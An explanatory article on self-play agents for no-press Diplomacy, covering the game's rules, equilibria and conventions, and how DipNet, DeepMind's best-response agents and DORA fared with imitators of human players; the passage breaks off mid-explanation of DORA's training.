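# No-press Diplomacy agents trained by self-play and how they fare with human players

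## How no-press Diplomacy and self-play work

Diplomacy is a seven-player board game designed by Allan B. Calhamer. Each player runs one of the great powers of Europe in the years before the First World War and tries to take over most of the map. In the ordinary game, players talk before every turn, forming alliances and making promises that they often break. No-press Diplomacy is the same game without these messages, which players call "press". Players still need to find allies and work with them, but they can communicate only through the orders they give their armies and fleets.

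Between 2019 and 2022, researchers at the Mila institute in Montreal, DeepMind and Meta (formerly Facebook) built programs, or agents, for no-press Diplomacy. All three groups tried self-play, in which an agent learns from games against current or past copies of itself. Self-play had worked extremely well in chess and Go. Diplomacy is harder because an agent that has only cooperated with its own copies may learn ways of cooperating that no human shares. This concern applies most to DORA, which Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues introduced in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), because it learned without any human games. DORA beat top human players in a two-player version of Diplomacy.

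### The rules

The map has 75 locations, including 34 supply centers that each support one army or fleet. The seven powers (Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey) start with three centers and three units each, except Russia, which has four of each. The other 12 centers start unowned, according to Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023). A game year has a spring turn and a fall turn. After the fall turn, players gain the centers their units occupy and keep any they already owned that no other player has occupied. They then build or disband units to match their number of centers. The first player to hold 18 centers wins. Before then, the surviving players can agree to a draw. Of the 156,468 human games, with and without press, that Paquette, Lu and colleagues collected for *No Press Diplomacy* (2019), about 60% ended that way.

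Each turn, all players write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously. The only luck in the game is the initial lottery over who plays which country. A unit can hold (stay where it is), move to a neighboring location, support another unit, or, if it is a fleet at sea, convoy an army across the water. All units have the same strength, and only one can stand in a province at a time. An unsupported unit therefore cannot push out a unit that stays put, and if two unsupported units move to the same empty province, they "bounce" and neither gets in.

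Players can break such deadlocks with support orders. A supporting unit gives up its own move and adds its strength to one specific move or hold by another unit. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. France orders its army in Paris to move to Burgundy, and Germany orders its army in Munich to move there too. The two armies have equal strength, so both stay where they are. If France also orders its army in Marseilles to support the move from Paris, France has a strength of two against Germany's one, and the army from Paris enters Burgundy.

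But an attack on the supporting unit can cut its support. If Italy moves a unit from Piedmont against Marseilles in the same turn, the French support is cut even though the Italian unit doesn't get into Marseilles. The French and German armies are then one against one, and they bounce. Germany has kept France out of Burgundy, but only because of Italy's attack. The exception is an attack from the province into which the support is given, which cuts the support only if it drives the supporting unit out.

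A unit can support another player's unit without that player's agreement, and the other player can't refuse the support. But the support must match the move. In the rulebook's example, an army in Bohemia supports an army in Munich in a move to Silesia, but the army in Munich goes to Tyrolia instead. The support then has no effect and isn't transferred to anything else. Convoy orders must match too. England can carry an army from London to Tunis in a single turn using a chain of two English fleets and one French fleet, but if one fleet's order names a different destination from the army's, the army doesn't move. Two players who both want to cooperate can therefore waste a turn because they had different moves in mind.

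A unit has 26 valid orders on average, and Bakhtin and colleagues report that one player often has more than 10^20 possible combinations of orders on a single turn, too many for any program to check them all. Because everyone moves at once, a player who always does the same thing in the same position becomes predictable, so good play usually involves some randomness.

### Finding allies without talking

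A power starts with three or four of the 22 units on the board and has to reach 18 centers. All units are equally strong, so this is very difficult when every neighbor is hostile. Anthony and colleagues say the game's design makes it impossible to win without help from others. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) calls cooperation "almost essential", which seems the safer claim, since a player whose neighbors all blunder could presumably win alone. The help is temporary because only one player can win outright. When a player gets close to 18 centers, the others commonly join forces to force a draw.

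Without press, players use their orders as signals. According to an article in The Diplomatic Pouch, a Diplomacy magazine, declaring war is probably the easiest message to send this way, since even players who are allowed to talk mostly declare war simply by attacking. Friendship is harder to signal. Paquette and colleagues describe players who propose an alliance by supporting a neighbor's unit, or who suggest a move by supporting it before the neighbor has thought of making it. Some propose a draw by ordering a convoy to Switzerland, which no unit can enter. If the game software accepts impossible orders, players can use those as signals too. For example, Russia can order its army in St. Petersburg to support a move from Paris to London. The order does nothing on the map, but France may take the hint and attack England.

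Paquette and colleagues counted the support orders in their human games and found that players offer each other help about equally often with and without talk. Supports for another power's unit made up 14.7% of all supports in no-press games and 14.4% in games with private messages. But the help mattered less often in no-press games, where 7.7% of these supports were effective, meaning that the attack or defense would have failed without them. In games with private messages, 23.6% were effective.

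They conclude that talking makes cooperation more effective, which is probably right, but the 7.7% is an imperfect measure of failed cooperation. A support may have no effect because the other player made a different move, but also because the move would have succeeded anyway, or because the supporting player only meant it as a friendly gesture.

### Scores, the even share and the one-versus-six test

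A player who wins outright gets the whole game, a score of 1. For draws most of this research uses the sum-of-squares score. If player i holds Cᵢ centers at the end, then

score of player i = Cᵢ² / (C₁² + C₂² + … + C₇²).

If four players survive to a draw with 12, 10, 8 and 4 centers, the squares are 144, 100, 64 and 16, which sum to 324, so the scores are 44.4%, 30.9%, 19.8% and 4.9%. The leader has three times as many centers as the smallest survivor and nine times the score. Draw-size scoring, another common system, would give each of the four 25%. A small power can then be content to survive, whereas sum-of-squares scoring gives players a reason to fight for every extra center.

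The scores in each game add up to 1, so the seven players average 1/7, or about 14.3%. Each player should expect this even share if all seven are equally good and the games are spread fairly over the seven countries. The spread matters because some countries are harder to play. In the human games that Paquette and colleagues studied, Austria ended in defeat 48.1% of the time and Turkey 26.0%.

Researchers mostly compare two agents with the one-versus-six test, in which one copy of agent A plays many games against six copies of agent B. The result is A's average score. If A gets 40%, the six copies of B share the other 60% and average 10% each. If A gets 2%, they average a little over 16%. A score above 14.3%, or one-seventh, means that A does better than the average copy of B.

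The result of the reverse test, with one B among six A's, doesn't follow from the result of the first. If only strength mattered, the stronger agent should score above the even share when it is alone, and the weaker one below. But both agents can do badly when alone, and then neither result by itself is enough to tell which is the better player. The lone agent has to fit in with six players who are used to each other, so a low score may reflect poor play or a poor fit.

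### What self-play can promise with two players

An agent of this kind usually has a policy network, which takes in the position and assigns a probability to each set of orders the agent might play. It often also has a value network, which estimates from the position how the game will end for each player. In self-play, copies of the agent take all the seats. Training then shifts the policy toward orders that turned out well and corrects the value estimates, and the cycle repeats with the new version. Some agents start as imitation models, which researchers have trained to predict what humans did in recorded games. An agent trained from scratch starts with random networks and sees no human games in training. In both cases, how well an order turns out depends on what the other players do, and in self-play those players are copies of the agent.

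Two ideas from game theory help to say where such a process might end up. A best response is the strategy that scores highest against given, fixed strategies of the others. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which everyone is playing a best response to everyone else, so that no player gains by changing strategy alone. Written out, if V is a player's expected score, the condition is that for every player i and every alternative strategy,

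Vᵢ(current strategies of all) ≥ Vᵢ(i switches to the alternative, the others stay as they are).

A related measure is exploitability: how much a best response gains against an agent whose strategy is held fixed.

Support for self-play comes from two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest case. If both players throw each sign a third of the time, neither can do better by changing, so this is an equilibrium. A player who sticks to that mix will break even on average against any opponent, without knowing anything about them, though the player will do no better than that even against somebody who throws rock every time.

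In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always trains a best response to its latest self will cycle through the three moves forever instead of reaching the equilibrium. Better methods use the whole history of play. In fictitious play, each player responds to the average of what the others have done so far. In regret matching, each player tracks how much better every alternative would have done and plays the alternatives in proportion to that regret. In two-player zero-sum games, the average strategies from these methods approach a Nash equilibrium. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) adds that self-play could in principle solve any finite two-player zero-sum game, given enough computing power and memory.

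If a two-player zero-sum game has several equilibria, it does no harm for the agent to learn one while its opponent plays another. To see why, suppose the first player's strategy A and the second player's strategy B form an equilibrium, and A′ and B′ form another, with all results counted in the first player's points.

- Against B, the first player cannot gain by switching from A to A′, so the pair (A, B) yields at least as much as (A′, B).
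- Against A′, the second player wants the first player's points to be low and already has a best response in B′, so (A′, B) yields at least as much as (A′, B′).

Hence (A, B) yields at least as much as (A′, B′). The same argument with the two equilibria swapped gives the opposite inequality, so they have the same value. The pair (A′, B) also has that value and is itself an equilibrium. Equilibrium strategies are therefore interchangeable, and the game has a single value. An agent can learn its half of any equilibrium on its own, and that strategy will form an equilibrium with whichever equilibrium strategy a stranger has learned.

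### What changes with seven

No-press Diplomacy is still zero-sum, but only in the sense that the scores always add up to 1. With seven players, two can both gain at the expense of the other five. This makes cooperation possible, and the guarantee fails in two places.

The first gap is in the learning process. With more than two players, nobody has proved that regret matching reaches a Nash equilibrium, except in some special kinds of game. In general it reaches a weaker coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no player would do better by committing in advance to one fixed action. The players' actions in such a pattern may be correlated in ways that players randomizing independently can't reproduce. This gap is perhaps the less serious of the two, because methods without a proof can still work well in practice, as they did in six-player poker.

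The second problem would remain even if an agent found a perfect Nash equilibrium. An equilibrium strategy is guaranteed to be a best response only to the other strategies in that equilibrium. Anthony and colleagues point out that a best response can do arbitrarily badly against other strategies. With seven players, equilibria are also no longer interchangeable.

### Two allies and one province

A small example shows how this goes wrong. Bakhtin and colleagues describe two players who would both benefit from attacking a third but have to settle which unit attacks and which one supports. In this illustration, which uses invented point values, two allies, West and East, face a province defended by an enemy unit. To take it, one ally must move in and the other must support that move. The ally who moves gets the province, worth 3 points, and the one who supports gets 2 points from having a weaker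 enemy next door. If both move, they bounce, and if both support, nobody attacks. Each cell of the table lists West's points first.

| | East moves | East supports |
|---|---|---|
| **West moves** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **West supports** | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

If both players expect West to move and East to support, West gets 3 by moving and would get 0 by supporting. East gets 2 by supporting and would get 0 by moving. Neither player gains by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. By the same reasoning, "East moves, West supports" is one too. Game theorists call each a convention, one of several workable ways to coordinate, which works for a player only if the others follow it too.

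In a third equilibrium, both players randomize. If East moves with probability q, West expects 3(1 − q) points from moving and 2q from supporting. West is willing to randomize only if these are equal, which gives q = 3/5. The game is symmetrical, so West must also move with probability 3/5. The attack succeeds when exactly one of them moves, which happens with probability 2 × 3/5 × 2/5, or 48%. Without a shared convention, each player therefore expects 1.2 points, whereas under either convention even the player who always supports would get 2.

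A self-play agent learns this game by playing both sides, with one copy as West and one as East. At the start of training the copies behave more or less randomly. Suppose West happens to move 70% of the time and East 50%. West expects 1.5 from moving and 1.0 from supporting, so training makes West move more. East expects 0.9 from moving and 1.4 from supporting, so training makes East support more. These changes reinforce each other until West always moves and East always supports. The game favors neither side as the mover, so if East had started out moving 70% of the time and West 50%, the agent would have learned "East moves" instead.

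Then the agent meets a human who learned the convention "East moves". If the agent sits in the west, both move, bounce, and get 0. If the agent sits in the east, both support and again get 0. Yet the agent plays perfectly by the standards of its copies, and the human plays perfectly by the standards of other humans. Against this human, the agent would have earned 2 points by supporting from the west and 3 by moving from the east. But it had no incentive to learn either, because none of its copies behaves like the human, and more training would only have reinforced its own convention.

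In 2022 Bakhtin and colleagues used language to make the same point. An agent that learns a cooperative game with free communication through self-play, without human data, will almost certainly not learn to speak English. They thought more computing power wouldn't fix this, because there may be arbitrarily many conventions for cooperating, and humans may use only a small part of them.

Coordination is in some ways easier in the real game than in the example. Allies see each other's orders after every turn and can adjust if they know how to interpret them. Much of Diplomacy also involves coordinating one's own units, which doesn't require a partner. But a real alliance involves many choices of this kind, such as which region to attack and when, and allies can fail to coordinate on any of them. A mismatch between self-play agents and humans is therefore possible in theory, but experiments are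 needed to determine how large it is in practice and whether it explains any particular agent's results.

### Two senses of "poor partner"

People who call an agent a poor partner for humans may mean that it scores badly in games with them, or that its allies gain little from the alliance. In the two-ally example, both happen together because a mismatch leaves both players with nothing. In the full game, one can happen without the other. An agent that accepts support, never returns it and takes its ally's centers at the right moment could score very well and be a terrible partner. An agent that faithfully supports its neighbor until the neighbor turns on it may score badly even though the neighbor gained a lot from the alliance.

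An average score measures only how well the agent does for itself. Suppose an agent plays many games with six humans and averages 14.3%. Because the scores in each game add up to 1, the humans also average 14.3%, whether the agent's allies did well or were the first to be eliminated. To find out what the allies gained, one would have to look at the orders to see how often the agent supports another player's unit and how often that unit makes the supported move. One could also compare how a human does next to the agent with how the same human does next to another human.

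## Self-play agents that started from human games: DipNet and DeepMind's agents

The first deep neural network agents for no-press Diplomacy were trained to imitate human players and then trained further by self-play. One reason for starting with human games was that an agent that begins with random orders has an enormous number of bad ones to work through. Bakhtin and colleagues noted in 2021 that earlier attempts at games with so many possible actions had relied on human data or hand-designed rewards.

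A human start also affects which conventions the agent learns. Suppose the copies playing the two allies again start with a human habit in which East moves 70% of the time and West moves 30%. West then expects 0.9 points from moving and 1.4 from supporting, while East expects 2.1 from moving and 0.6 from supporting. Training therefore strengthens the convention humans already use instead of settling on one by chance.

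Starting self-play from human games preserves only the human habits that hold up against a player looking for gain. If humans support a neighbor out of goodwill, and the neighbor can take the support and give nothing back, training will teach the agent to exploit that goodwill. The agent's play moves away from human play as self-play continues, which researchers call drift.

### DipNet and its self-play version

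Paquette and colleagues trained their imitation model, DipNet, to predict a player's orders from the current position and the previous turn's orders, which show who has been helping or attacking whom. The network chooses orders for one unit at a time, so that each order can fit the ones before it. On games outside the training set, it picked the human's order for 61.3% of units when given the human's earlier orders from the same turn. It matched a player's complete set of orders 23.5% of the time.

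After learning from human games, DipNet was trained further with advantage actor-critic (A2C), which makes orders more likely if they led to better results than the value network had estimated. The same network played all seven countries for about a million steps. Half of the reward came from gaining and losing supply centers during the game, and half came from the final result. An outright winner got 34 points, while players in a draw split 34 points in proportion to their centers.

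Self-play didn't improve DipNet's rating. On TrueSkill, which estimates skill from game results, the imitation version scored 28.1 and the self-play version 27.4, a difference Paquette and colleagues do not consider significant. Both rated higher than Albert, the best of the earlier rule-based programs, which scored 24.5.

The one-versus-six tests were less even. A lone self-play agent won 14.0% of its games outright against six imitators, so the imitators averaged at most 14.3% each. But a lone imitator among six self-play agents won only 6.2% of its games and was defeated in 52.1%.

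Self-play made DipNet stronger among other self-play agents but, on balance, seems to have left its results against imitators about the same. In their 2022 paper, Bakhtin and colleagues agree on the first point but say that the self-play version played worse against imitators. There is little sign of this in the data. When Anthony and colleagues at DeepMind tested the same two agents, the self-play version averaged 15.1% against six imitation DipNets, and a seventh imitation DipNet in the same seat averaged 14.2%, with a margin of error of half a point either way. The self-play version did score lower against six copies of DeepMind's own imitation model, with 15.3% to the imitation version's 16.3%.

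DipNet's cooperation changed more than its score. Paquette and colleagues ran 1,000 games in which copies of one version played all seven countries, and counted how often a power supported another power's unit. The last column of the table is the product of the other two.

| Players | Share of supports that went to another power | Share of those that were effective | Effective ones per 1,000 supports |
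|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, no-press | 14.7% | 7.7% | 11.3 |
| DipNet, imitation | 7.4% | 10.2% | 7.5 |
| DipNet, self-play | 9.1% | 5.3% | 4.8 |

After self-play, DipNet offered help more often, but the help that made a difference fell by about a third. Every partner was a copy of the same agent, so unfamiliar partners can't explain the drop. Paquette and colleagues compare this to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do well by cooperating over many rounds but each gains in any single round by defecting. Simple methods from the same family as A2C also fail to learn cooperation in that game. DipNet therefore seems more likely to have lost cooperation during self-play than to have developed a private convention for it.

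DeepMind also trained an agent with its own version of A2C, starting from its own imitation model and giving no rewards for capturing centers during the game. The agent's score against six imitators rose for about three million steps and then gradually fell. This pattern could come from drift or from training that was going wrong.

### Sampled Best Response

Anthony and colleagues had more success with a different method, which they call best response policy iteration. Their agents also started by imitating human play. They trained the initial policy and value networks on the human games that Paquette and colleagues had collected, using an equal mixture of games with and without press.

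At the center of the method is a way to improve on a given policy. An exact best response would require a search through all possible orders over all remaining turns, so the agents use an approximation, Sampled Best Response, which looks one turn ahead:

1. Draw a set of orders for the other six players from a policy that stands for how they play. Training used two such sets per turn.
2. Draw a number of candidate orders for the agent itself. Training used 16, each covering all of the agent's units.
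3. Combine every candidate with every set from the first step, apply the rules, and let the value network estimate how good the resulting position is for the agent.
4. Average the estimates for each candidate and play the candidate with the highest average.

In symbols, if s is the current position, c a candidate, b₁ to b_B the sampled orders of the others, T the rules of the game and v the value network's estimate, then

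estimated value of c = (1/B) × [v(T(s, c, b₁)) + … + v(T(s, c, b_B))].

All candidates face the same sampled orders, so none of them looks better just because it met friendlier neighbors.

Suppose France is choosing between supporting a German attack and keeping its units at home (the numbers are again invented). In the first sample Germany attacks, and in the second it doesn't. The support is worth 0.24 in the first case and 0.12 in the second, an average of 0.18. Staying at home is worth 0.16 in both, so France supports the attack. If Germany had attacked in neither sample, the support would have averaged 0.12 and France would have stayed at home.

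France will therefore help Germany only with moves that Germany's policy is likely to produce. The method finds a good reply to the other players' current habits, but it never tries having two allies adopt a new habit together. If the habits come from human games, the first round of training builds on human ways of cooperating. After that, the habits come from the agent's own earlier versions.

### IBR, FPPI-1 and FPPI-2

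DeepMind trains an agent by having copies of it play whole games, choosing their orders by Sampled Best Response. The policy network then learns to predict the chosen orders, and the value network learns to predict the results. The next round of games uses the improved networks. DeepMind's three main agents differ in which earlier versions they respond to and learn from.

Iterated best response (IBR), the simplest method, responds in each round only to the latest version of the policy. It would cycle forever in rock-paper-scissors, and Anthony and colleagues found that it also fails with exact best responses in Colonel Blotto, a small game in which players divide coins among several fields and try to win the most fields. IBR did much better in Blotto with sampled responses, probably because sampling adds the randomness that good play needs. It also worked in Diplomacy, where nearly every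 saved version of the agent beat all earlier versions.

The other two agents use fictitious play policy iteration (FPPI), which approximates a response to the average of past play. In FPPI-1, the network learns that average directly. Before each training game, the program picks one of the rounds so far at random, and all seven copies play that round's best response, so the network learns a mixture of all the responses.

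FPPI-1 has two weaknesses. It keeps imitating old and possibly poor play, and averaging past play can lose information about which orders belong together. Suppose "West moves, East supports" was the habit in half the past rounds and "East moves, West supports" in the other half. A network that predicts each player separately will have each one move half the time, regardless of what the other does. They will then fail to coordinate half the time, even though the players coordinated in every past round.

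FPPI-2 avoids this by training its network on only the latest best response, while keeping the older networks and sampling the other players' orders from them. Each draw uses the same old network for all six players, so that allies' orders remain consistent with each other. FPPI-2 can also use the newest value network and candidate orders, however old the opponents' network is.

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote in 2022 that DeepMind had modified fictitious play to reduce drift from human conventions, but Anthony and colleagues say they did so to avoid cycling and predictable play. The candidate orders are a more direct link to human play. In all three main agents, half of the candidates come from the original imitation model throughout training. The agent is not penalized for rejecting them, but it always has some human-like orders to choose from.

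### Scores against imitators and against trained agents

DeepMind scored its tests with draw-size scoring instead of the sum-of-squares system. If a game reached a time limit of about 80 game years, the survivors shared the point equally. The even share is still 14.3%, but the scores aren't directly comparable with sum-of-squares results. The agents also trained on a slightly different reward, in which a draw gave each player a share proportional to its centers.

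Each row of the table represents six identical opponents, and each column gives one agent's average score against them. Each score has a margin of error of half a point.

| Six opponents | One DipNet, imitation | One DipNet, self-play | One FPPI-1 | One IBR | One FPPI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet, imitation | 14.2% | 15.1% | 26.4% | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| DipNet, self-play | 8.3% | 14.2% | 28.0% | 30.5% | 32.5% |
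| DeepMind imitators | 16.3% | 15.3% | 25.9% | 25.8% | 20.8% |
| FPPI-1 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 14.4% | 20.3% | 22.4% |
| IBR | 1.8% | 1.7% | 7.4% | 12.9% | 13.8% |
| FPPI-2 | 0.8% | 0.9% | 4.5% | 10.9% | 12.7% |

All three DeepMind agents score above an even one-seventh share against imitators, and a single imitator scores almost nothing against six of them. This was the first clear success for self-play in the full seven-player game.

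In Anthony and colleagues' figures, FPPI-2 is not the best of their three methods against either kind of imitator, although they write that it is the best against every opponent. Against six imitation DipNets, FPPI-2 is the weakest of the three and FPPI-1 the strongest, by seven points. Against the other four opponents, the order is reversed. FPPI-2 therefore does best among agents trained by self-play but gains least among imitators of humans. In a mixed population that Meta later used, FPPI-2 averaged only about 9%.

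During training, all three agents improved quickly against DipNet and then leveled off, but they kept improving against a mixture of 15 agents from DeepMind's own training runs. In later training, then, they learned a lot about playing with each other but little about playing with imitators of human players.

FPPI-2 had not reached the highest possible score against DipNet, since FPPI-1 scored 26.4%. A test with extra search suggests another explanation, that better replies to FPPI-2's style of play help little against players with a different style. Anthony and colleagues let FPPI-2 run a larger Sampled Best Response before each move, with its own network standing in for the other players. This raised its score from 12.7% to 35.0% against six FPPI-2 networks from other training runs, but only from 19.4% to 20.0% against six imitation DipNets. But the same search raised its score against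 DeepMind's own imitation agents from 20.8% to 32.2%, so this explanation is incomplete.

In games between agents from different training runs of the same method, lone IBR and FPPI-2 agents averaged 12.9% and 12.7%. A NeurIPS reviewer of Anthony and colleagues' paper thought this was too far below one-seventh (14.3%) to be chance. Differences in strength between runs should roughly cancel out if each run takes its turn as the lone agent. A plausible explanation is that each run developed its own conventions, so an agent from another run fitted in slightly less well. However, the effect is small, FPPI-1 shows no such loss at 14.4%, and nobody has tested this explanation.

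### Does beating DipNet make an agent stronger?

The same reviewer raised a more basic objection to the results against DipNet. The agents' first round of training computes a best response to a model that learned from the same human games as DipNet. If DipNet were a player who favored rock, such an agent would learn to beat it by playing paper, without being any stronger in general. The reviewer suggested a test against Albert, which had no part in the training. Anthony and colleagues ran this test for FPPI-2, and the reviewer accepted that the agent was stronger than DipNet. The conference's summary of the reviews still included a request to make clear that training effectively started from a best response to the baseline.

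The objection also matters for cooperation. An agent may score high against six imitators because it fits in with human habits or because it exploits human-like mistakes, and FPPI-1's 26.4% could reflect either.

The reviewer expected the scores against DipNet to peak early and then fall, as the agents moved away from their first best response. The three main agents' scores leveled off instead, perhaps because of the steady supply of human candidates. Anthony and colleagues trained 15 variants that bear on this, with different sources of candidates and different past versions as opponents. The table shows averages over the three variants with each source.

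| Source of candidates in training | One agent against six DipNets | One agent against six drawn from the 15 | One DipNet against six of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human imitation model only | 25.5% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
| Half human model, half latest network | 21.4% | 15.5% | 1.5% |
| Latest network only | 13.7% | 14.4% | 1.6% |

Without human candidates, the agents score slightly less than an even share against six DipNets, but they are far from weak. The FPPI-2 variant without human candidates scores 13.2% against DipNets and 17.4% in the mixed group of trained agents. The main FPPI-2, which uses human candidates, scores about six percentage points higher against DipNets but only 0.2 points higher in the mixed group.

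This is probably DeepMind's best evidence of drift. Both variants start from the same imitation model, use the same learning method, and are about equally strong among trained agents, but only the one that kept receiving human-like orders does well among imitators. Anthony and colleagues suggest that these orders keep the agents closer to DipNet's style, which helps them play in a population of DipNets.

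Another possible explanation is that human candidates help because they include good replies to human mistakes, replies that a network trained among strong players would stop proposing. Either way, the agent has lost something useful for playing with human-like players. But only the first explanation involves cooperation, and the scores don't show whether the DipNets next to the agent gained anything from having it as an ally.

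### How easily the agents can be beaten

Anthony and colleagues also looked for strategies, called exploiters, that do well against six copies of each final agent. The exploiters used Sampled Best Response with samples of the target agent's play. The strongest took candidate moves from both the human model and the target, and used the target's value network. They scored 48%, more than three times the even share of one in seven. Training did little to reduce this figure. The agents were therefore far from a Nash equilibrium.

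A second kind of exploiter got only a few samples of the target's orders and took its value network from an unrelated training run. This is a rough model of a person who learns an agent's weaknesses over a few games, as people had done with earlier Diplomacy programs. With four samples per turn, the exploiter's advantage was about 13 percentage points against IBR, 14 against FPPI-2 and 26 against FPPI-1, which was the best of the three against DipNet.

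Low exploitability doesn't prove skill, though. Anthony and colleagues point out that seven agents could follow a fixed script and unite against anyone who departs from it. An exploiter would gain nothing against them, and a newcomer who didn't know the script would do badly, however skilled. The script would be an extreme case of a convention that outsiders don't share.

### How the agents treat their neighbors

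To see how training changed the agents' behavior, Anthony and colleagues analyzed the first ten years of 1,000 games for each network. Copies of the network, or agents trained separately by the same method, played all the seats. The researchers compared these games with human games, with and without press. They counted how often a player supported another power's unit and how often that support succeeded, meaning that the unit made exactly the supported move or, if the support was for a hold, stayed put.

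After best response training, the agents supported other powers' holds much less often and their moves much more often. Supporting a move takes more precise coordination, because the other power must order that exact move on the same turn, whereas a unit supported to hold only has to stay put. The trained agents had therefore come to rely more on support that requires them to guess another power's orders, and they had learned to guess by playing with agents like themselves. This analysis covers only games among agents, so it doesn't show how well their guesses would match a human's orders.

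The A2C agent in this comparison offered both kinds of support less often, but its supports succeeded more often. This seems to conflict with DipNet's record, where self-play made supports more frequent and less effective, but the two teams measured support differently. Paquette and colleagues calculated foreign supports as a share of all supports, while DeepMind calculated them as a share of all orders. Paquette and colleagues also checked whether a support made a difference, while DeepMind checked only whether the other unit's order matched.

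Anthony and colleagues also measured peace between neighbors. They counted two powers as in conflict on a turn if either moved against the other's units or centers, or helped another power do so. The best response agents were at peace with their neighbors less often than before, but a peaceful turn predicted another peaceful turn about as well. These agents therefore still seem to have had lasting friends and enemies, but fewer friends. A2C did more damage to stable alliances, because its agents also fought more than before and their relations on one turn became less predictive of their relations on the next.

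### DipNet as a stand-in for humans

DeepMind used DipNet as a proxy for human players because it imitates them. This makes it possible to run thousands of games, but the proxy is imperfect. Bakhtin and colleagues noted in 2022 that imitation models tend to play worse than the people they learned from, in chess and Go as well as in Diplomacy. An agent can exploit such weaknesses in DipNet without being able to do the same against a person. DipNet's input also includes the orders from only one previous turn, whereas a human can remember a betrayal from years earlier in the game.

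A model that predicts human orders accurately can still play unrealistically. The DeepMind imitation model that predicted them best did worse in games than a slightly less accurate one, averaging 13.3% against six DipNets instead of 17.7%. Anthony and colleagues found that it sometimes ordered all its units to hold, turn after turn. It had apparently learned this from the records of online games that people had abandoned, which show the same pattern.

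Two years later, DeepMind's Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) gave these agents a simple language for making agreements before each turn, in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game*. In one version, two agents could promise not to attack each other. In another, they could agree on the exact orders each would give. The underlying policy stayed the same. With binding agreements on exact orders, the agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as those that couldn't. With binding peace agreements, they won up to 56% more often.

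These gains suggest that the original agents had missed much of the benefit of cooperation, even when playing with copies of themselves, and that any conventions they had learned in self-play were a poor substitute for explicit agreements on orders. But Kramár and colleagues obtained these results in games between programs, as Anthony and colleagues had obtained theirs in 2020. There appears to be no published test of DeepMind's agents with human players.

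## DORA with two players: trained from scratch and better than top humans

The two-player version of DORA learned without any human games, unlike DeepMind's agents. It then beat some of the best human players of France vs. Austria, a two-player form of Diplomacy.

France vs. Austria keeps the ordinary map and rules. Each player takes one country's starting position, and all other centers start neutral, including the home centers of the absent powers (webDiplomacy player President Eden, *1v1 Megathread*, 2018). Both players still have an enormous number of orders to choose from, but neither has anyone to ally with. Bakhtin and colleagues used the variant to test how well DORA handles the number of possible orders without also having to deal with several other players.

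### How DORA plays a training turn

DORA has a value network and a policy network, called the proposal network because it suggests sets of orders for the program to consider. Both start out random. In training, two copies of the agent play each other, and on every turn the program goes through these steps:

1. The proposal network draws 250 sets of orders for each player, and the program keeps up to 50 of the likeliest as candidates.
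2. The value network estimates the result of pairing each French candidate with each Austrian one, up to 2,500 pairs in all.
3. Regret matching uses these estimates to compute an approximate Nash equilibrium for this one turn, which gives every candidate a probability.
4. A double-oracle step looks for good orders that are missing from the candidates. If it finds any, the program adds them and computes the equilibrium again.
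5. Each copy draws its orders from its equilibrium probabilities. One time in ten it picks a candidate at random instead, so that training also covers less usual positions. In the opening turns it does this much more often.

DeepMind's Sampled Best Response picks the single best reply to the other players' fixed habits. DORA lets both sides adjust to each other and usually ends up with a mixture of orders, which makes it harder to predict.

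### Regret matching on a small example

In *France vs Austria Bot Challenge* (2020–2021), a webDiplomacy forum thread, a player describes positions in which the defender must leave either Munich or Berlin unguarded for a turn. Suppose France is attacking Austria. The point values below come from an abstract example by Bakhtin and colleagues, which doesn't include the place names. Each cell lists France's points first.

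| | Austria guards Munich | Austria guards Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| **France attacks Munich** | −1, 1 | 2, −2 |
| **France attacks Berlin** | 1, −1 | −3, 3 |

France wants to attack the center that Austria leaves open, and Austria wants to guess where France will go. In regret matching, each player keeps a running total, called the regret, for each option. After every round the update is

new regret of an option = old regret + points the option would have scored − points the player's current mix would have scored on average,

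with both scores calculated against what the opponent did in that round. In the next round, the player chooses each option with a probability proportional to its regret and ignores options with negative regret. If no option has a positive regret, all are equally likely.

At first all regrets are zero, so both players choose 50–50. Suppose that in the first draw, France attacks Munich and Austria guards it. With Munich guarded, attacking Munich scores −1 and attacking Berlin scores 1, so France's 50–50 mix averages 0. France's regrets become −1 for Munich and 1 for Berlin. For Austria, guarding Munich scores 1 and guarding Berlin scores −2, so the mix averages −0.5 and the regrets become 1.5 for Munich and −1.5 for Berlin. So in round 2, France always attacks Berlin and Austria always guards Munich. The table shows one possible series of draws.

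| Round | Chance that France attacks Munich | Chance that Austria guards Munich | Draw | France's regrets afterward (Munich, Berlin) | Austria's regrets afterward (Munich, Berlin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | Attack Munich, guard Munich | −1, 1 | 1.5, −1.5 |
| 2 | 0% | 100% | Attack Berlin, guard Munich | −3, 1 | 1.5, 2.5 |
| 3 | 0% | 37.5% | Attack Berlin, guard Berlin | 2, 1 | −1, 4 |
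| 4 | 67% | 0% | | | |

The strategies swing back and forth as each player reacts to the other, and they may never settle. Their averages over all rounds do settle, because this is a two-player zero-sum game. France's average approaches attacking Munich 4/7 of the time, and Austria's approaches guarding Munich 5/7 of the time. Against that Austrian mix, France expects −1/7 points from either attack:

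- attacking Munich: 5/7 × (−1) + 2/7 × 2 = −1/7
- attacking Berlin: 5/7 × 1 + 2/7 × (−3) = −1/7

France can't gain by changing its mix, and a similar calculation shows that Austria can't either.

DORA runs 256 rounds of this on each turn, with up to 50 options per player instead of two. It also gives later rounds more weight, which works better in practice.

### How the two networks improve

The equilibrium gives each network something to learn from. The value network learns to predict what the position is worth if both players follow the equilibrium. If s is the position, a a set of orders for both players, σ(a) its probability in the equilibrium and f(s, a) the position it leads to, the update is

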